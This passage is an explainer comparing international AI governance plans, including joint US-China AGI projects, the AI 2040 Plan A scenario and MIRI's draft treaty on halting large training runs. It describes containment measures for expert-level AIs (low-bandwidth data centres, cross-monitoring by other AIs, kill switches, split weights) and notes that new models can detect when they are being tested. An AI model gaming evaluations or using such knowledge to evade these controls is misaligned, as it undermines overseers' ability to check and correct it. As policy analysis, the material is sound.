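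One reader objected that an aligned AGI could still help detect and stop dangerous ones. The reply was that it would usually have to do so against somebody's will, which only a state could do legally, so the proposal amounts to AI-assisted regulation. That seems right, but the argument has two weaker points. A government that can restrain a small developer may fail to restrain the leading companies, which have far more political influence. It is also hard to know what companies intend, because one that planned to shut down its rivals would have a strong reason to hide it.

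### How MIRI came to favour a treaty

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI's leading figures still described success as building an AGI that could end the danger, although they expected to fail. In March 2023, Yudkowsky argued for stopping AI by political means in his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for a worldwide shutdown. After MIRI turned to policy in 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for the general public that proposes, as Lawfare puts it, "suspending all efforts to make machines think". MIRI has since published a draft treaty.

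One defender of pivotal acts used to imagine an aligned AGI helping to create fast emulations of human minds. He now favours international agreements, along with research that would leave people better able to handle the technology later. The main reason for the change seems to be that he no longer thinks alignment is tractable enough for humanity to rely on.

Yudkowsky has also become somewhat more hopeful about politicians. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he recalls being asked about a proposed national ban on new data centres. He objected that it covered only one country, and its backers later added a restriction on exporting GPUs. He was amazed that his words might have had an effect. In 2022 he cited gain-of-function research to argue that governments would not act, but by 2026 he was citing nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, because Washington and Moscow cooperated on it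 despite hating each other. He still didn't say a treaty was likely.

### Would a joint act be more legitimate?

If the United States and China acted together, several of Critch's objections would be much weaker. Neither country would have to fear that the other would shut it down, and the strongest competitors would no longer be racing. Inspectors and diplomats could do much of the work, and they would not have to be willing to break the law. There would also be less pressure to act hastily with an untested AI, because the two countries could carry out a treaty without AGI.

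But well over three-quarters of humanity lives in other countries and would not have consented. If Washington and Beijing decided which data centres India or France could build, those countries' governments might react much as Critch expects rival companies to react, by hiding their projects or trying to get ahead. The two great powers could at least use their superior force to make such a race very hard to win, but that would not give them other countries' consent.

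To the objection that a few people would be deciding for everyone, Bensinger replies that a fire brigade puts out the fire before asking for everyone's input, because it would be absurd to hold a vote while the building burns. The analogy works for a brief emergency that leaves later decisions open. It is much less convincing for inspections that might last for decades, because other countries would have to wait that long for a say.

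Yudkowsky's defence of a ban relies on the difference between lawful and unlawful force. Under a good system of law, people know the rules and can avoid punishment by following them. A published treaty could offer other states that predictability, unlike a company that secretly prepared to destroy their computers. He admits that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest.

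Joint control would also leave power concentrated. Haldar argues in *AI doomers will doom us* that enforcing a moratorium on AI would require global government and a police state. His essay is polemical, and the amount of surveillance depends on what inspectors need to watch. Monitoring a few hundred large data centres would require far less surveillance than monitoring every personal computer. Still, Yudkowsky's questions to Critch about who would run the monitoring, and whether they would stay friendly, apply just as much to two governments as to one company. The US and China could restrain each other while they remained rivals, but they could also agree to keep the benefits of AI for themselves, and no third country would be strong enough to stop them.

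## How would a single joint US-China AGI project work?

A joint AGI project would pool the best researchers and chips of the United States and China and give both governments the resulting AI at the same time, so that neither could overtake the other. This works only if nobody outside the project is ahead of it, so some proposals would also ban private laboratories from doing the same work or keep them from getting enough chips to do it.

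### Why sharing could end the race

The most direct proposal for such a project is *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib. They think coming second in an AI race could mean annihilation, because the winner might gain complete military dominance. So a country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.

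They reject disarmament because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines, science and wealth that AI could bring, whereas a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or health care. AI models, however, are computer code, which people can copy at almost no cost. If each country gave the other every new model, neither could get ahead. But either could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. A joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem. As long as it is the best in the world, each government knows that nobody has a better model than the one it is getting.

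In the two-developer game from *Claim*, a developer whose rival is racing gains (1−p)(u₁−u₂)/2 by racing too, where p is the probability of catastrophe and u₁ and u₂ are the values of coming first and second. With the invented numbers used earlier, this gain is 0.45. If a joint project gives both developers the same AI, u₁ equals u₂ and the gain is zero, which removes the fear of losing to a rival. But the project's owners could still be reckless because they want the benefits soon. If AGI is worth 0.5 to each of them and p is 10%, rushing is worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 to each, which is better than the 0 they get from the status quo.

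### The OpenSeek proposal

Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". The merged laboratory would attract the best researchers from both countries with the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most computing power. Both governments would direct their AI investments into it, so it could quickly build the world's largest stock of compute.

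OpenSeek would train one base model and then fine-tune it (train it a little further) into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. Otherwise one country could run 10,000 times as many copies as the other, and sharing the same model would do little to reassure the country with fewer copies.

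Goldstein and Salib do not propose a board, a voting rule, a location or a way to divide the costs. Equal votes seem natural for two equal partners, but the rule for disagreements matters a lot. If both governments have to approve every large training run, either can stop one that it considers dangerous. If both have to agree before a run stops, either can keep a dangerous one going. Requiring both to approve each run is more cautious, but it also has a drawback. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a post on pooling AI development internationally, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, warns that a country with a secret project could use its votes to slow the joint one down while it catches up.

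Any hidden misalignment in the base model would probably end up in both national versions. Each government would want to check that the other's engineers had not made the base model secretly loyal to their own side. If each country holds a full copy of the model and half of the inference chips, either could use many of those chips to train the model further at home. This would be a breakout, an advance beyond the agreed limits that is meant to gain a decisive lead.

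Goldstein and Salib do not say that other companies would have to stop. But if an American company overtook OpenSeek, China would be behind again and the project would no longer reassure it. So both governments would have to hold back their own companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the US government might do this without nationalising them. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept national defence contracts and control the distribution of materials and services. A government project might take so much compute that nobody else could train a leading model. Experts dispute whether a president could do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

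### A consortium, a CERN and an Intelsat

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a legal monopoly instead. One institution would do all advanced AI research, and its member states would ban anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. They suggest starting at 10^24 FLOP and lowering the limit over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Cloud providers would block larger runs, which should be feasible because they already track how much compute their customers use. Members would also keep a register of AI chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

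MAGIC would develop AGI gradually rather than as soon as possible. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and redesign them until they were provably safe before moving on to slightly more capable models. If they could not prove that a model was safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The US and China could champion the project, but every country could join and share the benefits. Only vetted researchers would see the most advanced work. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. They do not specify voting shares. They also leave political feasibility aside, which is a big omission for a plan that depends on a worldwide ban.

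Other proposals take their name from CERN, the physics laboratory whose member countries jointly built and manage its expensive instruments. Brundage wants a growing coalition of companies and countries to start by making chips and data centres so secure that nobody could remove a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, unless many people took part in a highly visible series of decisions. The partners would then pool their safety research. After that, they would combine their computing power and algorithms to build superhuman AI, then distribute weaker versions of it around the world. He does not settle on a voting rule, but suggests that riskier decisions need approval from more parties and that randomly selected people make some of them. He is also unsure what to do about military uses.

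*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a European institution without the United States or China. A country's votes would depend partly on how much it invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over three years. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, so this budget would not buy anything close to a monopoly.

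The most detailed voting rules come from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had 60.1% of the votes in 1964, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

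Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules in a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important for making chips. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules would get 10%, and states and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only states could vote. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

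The founders' agreement is an essential check. Suppose companies bought all of the 23% and their shares did not count in votes. The United States would then have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority. The draft treaty leaves out the founders' agreement, so under this reading the United States could decide everything alone.

China could join but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept it as one. Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead may share control with its allies when it sees an advantage in doing so. It is a weak precedent for working with a rival, because the United States set it up partly to win influence at the Soviet Union's expense, and the Soviets launched a competing system in 1971.

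*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies and encouraging people and states around the world to buy shares in them. It claims this would be more practical than an organization like CERN or Intelsat if AGI is near. Shares in an American company might give China some of the profits, but they would hardly reassure it about what the American military could do with the AI.

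| Design | Members | Votes | Model weights | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeek (Goldstein and Salib) | United States and China | Not specified | Each country gets its own version; custody of the base model not specified | No ban proposed |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Open to all states | Not specified | Stay in the consortium's isolated facility | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that falls over time |
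| CERN for AI (Brundage) | A growing group of companies and countries | Not fixed; wider approval for riskier decisions | Stay in secure data centres; partners release weaker versions | Continue, but should fall far behind |
| European CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada at first | Partly by investment; supermajority for major decisions | Member states' board approves major releases | Continue |
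| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founders; others may join, including China | United States 52%; two-thirds for major decisions | Project owns them; each founder holds an encrypted part | Need permission above 10^27 FLOP |

For a US-China project, the most important difference between OpenSeek and Forethought's design is probably how they handle the model's weights. Under OpenSeek, each government feels safe because it has the model. In Forethought's design, if engineers can make it work, each founder holds an encrypted part of the weights, and nobody can use them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. With only two founders, neither could run the model without the other. A government that distrusts its partner may prefer its own copy in case the partnership collapses. But split weights look better for preventing a catastrophe, because two national copies are only as safe as the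 less careful government makes them.

### Safety and security inside the project

A joint project would need at least the safeguards of a careful national one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven groups of safeguards for a project run by the US government. Technical staff would report on risks at regular intervals, after every set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous capabilities. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A joint project would have to alert Washington and Beijing at the same time, or one government might suspect the other of hiding something.

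Any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, but extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people. Before training a model, using it inside the project or giving it access to new systems, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. A supermajority of a board of civilian experts would then have to approve that step. If each country appointed half of the board, neither could approve a step alone.

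Hastings-Woodhouse does not think anyone can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects the project will probably have to pause. A single project can set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor will ignore it, at least if no serious competitor remains.

Some of her safeguards would be harder to share. She wants protection for whistleblowers and an anonymous way to dissent. A Chinese engineer who halted a run that Beijing wanted would need protection from Beijing, which a treaty could hardly guarantee. She also proposes a division that tracks adversaries' progress, but each country's main adversary would co-own the project, so each government would probably keep that work outside it. Separate teams for auditing the project and estimating its risks would be easier to share, and each could include people from both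 countries.

The proposals also conflict over how to shut the project down. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to cut the data centres off from outside networks to prevent theft, which rules out remote shutdown. Both governments could instead station officials on site with the authority to turn everything off.

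Security also conflicts with openness. Brundage suggests testing whether the project can divide its algorithmic secrets among groups, so that a defector could not take all of them to a rogue project. But he worries that too much secrecy would make outsiders distrust the collaboration. In OpenSeek, though, American and Chinese researchers are supposed to learn freely from each other, so one who went home could take nearly everything.

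### The Baruch Plan

The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) tells its history. The plan grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which concluded that ordinary inspections and policing could not stop nuclear weapons from spreading. An international Atomic Development Authority would instead control the world's entire supply of uranium and thorium, starting at the mines. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

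The report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory. President Truman then asked the financier Bernard Baruch to turn it into a proposal for the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block them. On 14 June 1946, he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

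The Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections and give up its chance of building a bomb, in return for a promise that the Americans would disarm later. It wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it would not give up its veto. Negotiations continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers.

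The order of concessions would again be a problem. In 1946 the country without the bomb had to make the first irreversible concession. In a joint AGI project the leader would have to reveal its methods early, so the US would have at least as much reason to hesitate as China. OpenSeek avoids part of the problem because neither side has to give up AI and both get each model at once. The two sides could also bargain on more equal terms than in 1946, because China already has strong AI companies, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb.

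Inspections and sovereignty would be as difficult as before. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the plan's failure on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when it would benefit humanity. AI is also harder to monopolise than nuclear material. An authority could track chips much as it would have tracked uranium, but researchers can copy an algorithm or carry it in their heads.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this history that radical schemes can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". In a passage reproduced in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, they add that the world had already seen atomic bombs destroy cities. Governments may not get such a clear warning about AI before they have to decide. Signore Galilei suggests that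 a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted controls. One failure at the start of the Cold War is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that extreme danger and a bold proposal are not enough to secure an agreement.

### The main objections

Many Americans would object that a joint project would give their secrets to China. Splitting inference compute equally might also require Washington to help China obtain more advanced chips, which export controls are meant to prevent. Goldstein and Salib reply that peace only requires giving up "a shot at ruling the world". They are right that a lead is worth less if nobody can safely use it. If Gwern is right that the US lead is two years at most, many of the secrets would soon lose their value anyway. But if the project collapsed, China would keep what its researchers had learned. Brundage's order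 of steps would limit this loss, because the partners would work together on security and safety before pooling their best algorithms.

Critics also worry about theft, since one laboratory would hold the most valuable AI in the world. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thinks it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose secret while employing about 130,000 people at its peak, but it is a poor example because Soviet spies inside the project passed its secrets to Moscow. Brundage argues more convincingly that today's AI is far from secure, and that a joint project could have the best security engineers, who are now spread over many organisations, all protect the same system. The American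 and Chinese intelligence services would also have less reason to steal from each other.

A joint project could give a few people enormous power. *Taking control* (2023) says that a multinational consortium would allow democratic oversight of AI, but this is hard to believe of a project half-controlled by China, which does not hold competitive national elections. Brundage argues that countries can keep an AI in one place without giving one group control of it, much as governments regulate electricity monopolies. Forethought would forbid the project from building an AI that is loyal to any single country or person. It also expects members to demand checks because they fear each other, but it is thinking mainly of democracies.

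The most serious problem is that a joint project does not remove the need to look for hidden rivals. Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to share models because either country could keep a better one secret, but a joint laboratory would not prevent this either. China or the United States could send its second-best researchers to OpenSeek and keep its best at home to improve on the joint model. This covert project would start level with the leaders, without having to catch up first as covert projects normally do.

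Goldstein and Salib would presumably answer that a secret laboratory could not match one with the money, talent and chips of both countries. That is plausible if the secret laboratory has to repeat all of the joint one's work, but much less so if it only has to add a few improvements. Splitting the weights would make copying harder, though researchers could still take ideas home. Forethought and Hausenloy and colleagues therefore combine their joint projects with limits on training elsewhere. Checking that states obey those limits would require inspections in both countries, just as shared rules for separate projects would.

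## What rules could govern separate AGI projects under a shared agreement?

If inspectors have to work in both countries anyway, the United States and China could keep their AGI projects separate and hold them all to the same rules. Two proposals give detailed rules. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, would let companies keep training better models up to a limit that both governments raise together. A draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team would stop almost all such training, perhaps for decades.

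### Plan A's timetable

The AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its method as slowing research, forcing AI laboratories to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo as the plan's authors. They recommend the plan but do not predict that anyone will adopt it. In their story the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would.

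In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate existing chips, and move almost all of them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Controlling the supply is the easier part. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains on Astral Codex Ten that only a few companies, such as NVIDIA and Huawei, can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all of them in the United States, China or places that one of the two can strongly influence.

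Meanwhile, nobody may start a new training run. In hardlyworking1's summary, this temporary pause is worldwide, and data centres would probably run only existing models. A long negotiation over the rules for resuming training follows.

Training starts again in the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models and sell access to them, but only in monitored data centres and only up to a capability ceiling. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting AIs.

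In the scenario, the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities around 2035. By then the best AIs match top human experts in almost every profession, and are cheaper and faster. Without the deal, developers would have reached this level in 2030. Companies can still run more copies of these AIs, and a huge number of the copies do alignment research.

The pause ends in 2040 if that research has succeeded. Governments first give aligned AIs the final say over a few extremely dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary policy. The AIs then develop superintelligence. Alexander says the intelligence explosion comes so soon after the handover only to keep the story moving. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should give them until 2100. Ngo, who helped critique the plan before its release, would prefer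 a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says its authors would too.

### The Consortium

The governments coordinate through what the scenario calls the Consortium. Each country regulates its own companies, rather than leaving this to a global regulator, and everyone can check what the others are doing. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when staff on both sides planned the war together in constant contact without fully trusting each other. He expects hundreds of officials in each government to work like this, rather than stopping once a treaty is signed.

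Other countries would join later. They would get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but hardly any say in the rules.

The Consortium tries to make most of the improvement in AI come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Kokotajlo gives several reasons. Destroying data centres can undo progress that depends on them, but an algorithm can't be uninvented. He also suspects that a bigger version of a familiar model is only slightly more dangerous, whereas a new kind of model could break the methods that kept the old one under control. Plentiful chips also make it easier to use safety methods that need a lot of compute. Suppose the only reliable way to align an AI requires ten times as much compute for training and running it. Developers can meet that need if the world's compute grows tenfold in a year or two, but with a fixed stock of chips their work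 slows to a tenth of its former speed.

Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" for a renewed race. Like the commenter who wanted to restrict the supply of chips, he would limit compute and let software improve. If such an agreement failed, developers would still need time to build the data centres. Kokotajlo considers this a very reasonable alternative. *Plan A*, a post that suggests further work on the scenario, adds that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

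According to hardlyworking1, Larsen thinks building more data centres is a good idea only if covert projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable, and governments really would destroy the new chips if the deal collapsed. The last two conditions depend on equipment and institutions that do not exist yet.

### Why Plan A does not stop for good

Plan A expects any agreement to fail eventually, so it aims to get as much as possible out of one first. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, one co-author estimated about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

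Alexander also worries about chips and algorithms, which improve every year and may one day let a university laboratory train an AI that now takes a data centre the size of a city. Once such small facilities can train dangerous AIs, neither government could be sure that the other was not hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Preventing this could take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. During a delay, humanity would also still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help with. He thinks these considerations allow a delay of decades at most.

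Kokotajlo adds that governments can adjust the speed of the open projects to keep them ahead of any hidden one. The open projects still couldn't go very fast, because a hidden project would probably steal much of its progress from them.

The 2035 pause would hold AIs at the level of top experts, which Kokotajlo thinks is strong enough to transform the economy but weak enough for people to control with fairly ordinary methods. The AIs would stay in data centres with so little outgoing bandwidth that copying out their weights would take decades. Guards would search visitors for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the AIs in the data centres did and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

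One of Mowshowitz's readers doubts that it would contain expert-level AIs either. He wrote that "a million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event" (after the mathematician John von Neumann), and that no amount of regulation or transparency would keep so many brilliant agents under control. One of the plan's authors had asked him who would build superintelligence early, given that legal research would be open and illegal projects would have few chips. That is a good answer to concerns about people cheating, but it doesn't address the reader's concern about controlling the AIs themselves.

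This level is also worrying because, on the scenario's default path, these AIs are only two months from superintelligence. That timeline assumes developers work at full speed with all their chips, so a small covert project would take longer. But if a government or a leading company openly broke the agreement during the pause, the others might have very little time to react.

### The MIRI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. It argues that relying on such AIs to solve alignment would be an irresponsible gamble, because early ones may not be able to solve it quickly and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

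The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and inspectors check that developers use only approved methods. Smaller runs need no permission. These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. They expect governments to negotiate over the figure, which could be changed later.

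Nobody could keep chips with more total computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its top speed with 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs roughly 5×10^14 operations a second. Sixteen of them would therefore take about two weeks to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach the maximum of 10^24 FLOP. So somebody with a small private cluster could easily evade the approval rule, but would need years to exceed the maximum.

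The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council would make the agreement easier to adapt, because fewer parties would have to approve a change.

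They still want the rules to apply everywhere. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty lets countries keep their AI chips so that people can go on using existing models, but this means a country that quit could start a large training run soon afterwards. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country that quit might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else much longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to let countries keep the chips as a compromise between safety and political viability.

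The halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the exact test open, but suggest four conditions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of successfully solving alignment problems.
- Experts agree on which methods would work for a superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
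- Any new development takes place in a cautious project that the whole world can monitor.

Leaders could also insist on dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power first. Scher and colleagues think governments would want years to prepare for these other problems even if alignment turned out to be easy.

Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent.

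### One training run under both sets of rules

Suppose a company wants to start a training run of about 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 H100s would need almost four months to complete it.

The MIRI treaty forbids the run, which is 500 times the maximum size and 50,000 times the size allowed without approval. If the company had finished training before the treaty took effect, it could probably have kept selling the model, because the treaty restricts new training much more than the use of existing AI.

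Under Plan A, whether the company could start its run depends on the date. It could not start during the initial pause, and apparently neither could anyone planning a much smaller run, so Plan A seems stricter than the treaty for that period.

In the early 2030s the company could go ahead if it used an audited data centre, published what it was doing, and kept the model below the capability ceiling. Models trained with this much compute in 2025 could not match top experts in every profession, so a similar model would probably be allowed at some point before the ceiling reached that level. But with the algorithms of 2033, the same compute might produce a much more capable model that broke the rules. After 2035 the company could train an AI as good as the existing ones, but not a better one.

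A FLOP limit is easier to apply than a capability ceiling, because inspectors can estimate how much computation a run involves before it starts. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and Scher and colleagues point out that researchers have no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. The newest models can also usually detect when people are testing them. According to hardlyworking1, Plan A treats a harmful design getting past all the safeguards as the most worrying failure. Plan A's ceiling would allow far more useful AI than the treaty's limit, but regulators would have to judge every model correctly.

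### Should researchers publish everything or stop?

A limit on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. If this trend continued, developers could match the 5×10^26 FLOP model with only 10^24 FLOP in less than six years. In about ten years, they could match it with 10^22 FLOP, and anyone could train such a model without permission.

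Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute, and then a treaty based on counting chips would fail.

The MIRI treaty also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the inspections, but it exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments could monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they do not see how a halt could last without it.

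Plan A proposes nearly the opposite approach, called total research transparency. Companies would train models and serve customers in separate data centres. They would publish logs of everything that happens in the training centres, including each model's design and how they trained it and tried to align it. Customers' conversations with the AIs would stay private.

Companies would not publish the weights of their best models. A covert project could use them to start an intelligence explosion. Anyone with a model's weights can also easily remove its safeguards and might then use it to design biological weapons.

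*Total research transparency would be nice* describes research transparency as the main way to decide what the rules should be. Governments would look at each other's research, discuss anything they didn't like, and possibly agree to ban it.

Kokotajlo expects that publication would let alignment researchers everywhere learn from the most advanced models and let outsiders spot dangerous practices. It would also make it harder for a company or a president to give an AI a secret agenda. If OpenAI announced that its chatbot would promote the company's favourite candidate, users would be on their guard or leave, but a subtle, secret campaign could swing an election. He compares publication to the ingredients list on food packaging. Rival companies could also catch up more easily, which would prevent a monopoly and make discovering a better algorithm less profitable.

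In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, the reader who feared that somebody would publish an algorithm for superhuman AI on modest hardware proposed a stricter system. Only people with a security clearance could learn about advanced AI research, and passing it on would be a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, so neither government would have to fear the other's secrets. The reader pointed out that Washington has limited what experts may publish about military radar since the Second World War, as evidence that such restrictions can last. The reader also argued that science advances mostly because people give their ideas away, as Google did when it published the transformer.

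Kokotajlo replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI and companies' arguments that their models are safe. He was open to the stricter system if governments wanted it and could reduce these drawbacks. Another participant objected that if researchers found a way to run superintelligence on very little hardware, both governments would know about it and either could use it secretly. The reader accepted that this would still be terrible, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%, but thought that secrecy might delay the discovery and that any delay was worth having.

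Two parts of Plan A are somewhat at odds. Kokotajlo wants to slow algorithmic progress because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, but his transparency rule would spread every new algorithm around the world. That risk is reasonable as long as a dangerous AI requires a huge data centre, because governments can monitor those and forbid methods that look risky. If a few hundred chips are enough, publication helps the people inspectors are least likely to find. The case for transparency therefore depends a lot on how much compute future AIs will need, which nobody knows.

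Governments would also have to settle many disputes about what they saw. One reader of the scenario imagined an Indian company publishing a method that supposedly only makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, though the usual tests do not show it, and they suspect the published description leaves something out. American regulators have to decide whether to complain while also answering complaints about American companies. A ban on whole areas of research would avoid some of these arguments, but regulators would still have to decide which projects it covered.

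### What each plan would cost

Under both plans, the US would give up its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of the MIRI treaty, though they estimate that the lead over China was only about six months. Under Plan A, other companies and countries are supposed to catch up, and Alexander describes the result as an enforced tie. American companies would also have to teach their rivals how they train their models. Under the MIRI treaty, they could keep those methods secret, though inspections might expose some of them.

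The largest difference is in the benefits people would forgo. In the economic model that the AI Futures Project uses, the average person's wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. Growth becomes so fast that governments use tradable limits on compute and robots to hold it to roughly one doubling a year. They use the revenue to pay every American a dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and rises to the equivalent of $1.6 million by 2035. If these figures are anywhere near right, a halt through the 2030s would be enormously expensive.

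They may well be wrong. Ngo expects AI to progress and spread through the economy more slowly. If so, a halt would forgo fewer benefits, and Plan A would offer fewer in return for its extra risk. Kokotajlo himself thinks that if AI stopped improving today, people would still need about 20 years to work out how to use it, and its effect would be comparable to the internet's. The MIRI treaty would preserve most of those gains.

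Plan A's growth would also disrupt people's lives. Only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and Kokotajlo expects the changes to be "very bewildering and scary". The MIRI treaty would avoid most of that disruption, but Scher and colleagues admit that it would hurt the AI industry and financial markets.

Both plans would also give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues mention that governments would concentrate AI in supervised facilities, monitor training and track researchers, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Under Plan A, officials would decide which algorithms are safe and how much compute companies may use. Kokotajlo thinks transparency and competition would make a dictatorship less likely, but he concedes that shutting down AI might reduce that risk even more.

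| | Plan A | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Initial pause, then a capability ceiling that both governments raise together | Banned above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 |
| A run of 5×10^26 FLOP | Banned at first; later allowed if the company publishes its methods and the model is below the ceiling | Banned; 500 times the limit |
| Chips | Nearly all in audited data centres; many more built each year | No more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities |
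| Research | Published, except for model weights | Banned if it advances general AI or undermines inspections |
| Who decides | A consortium that the United States and China dominate | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China |
| When superintelligence becomes possible | 2040 in the scenario, later if alignment remains unsolved | When governments judge it safe, perhaps after decades |
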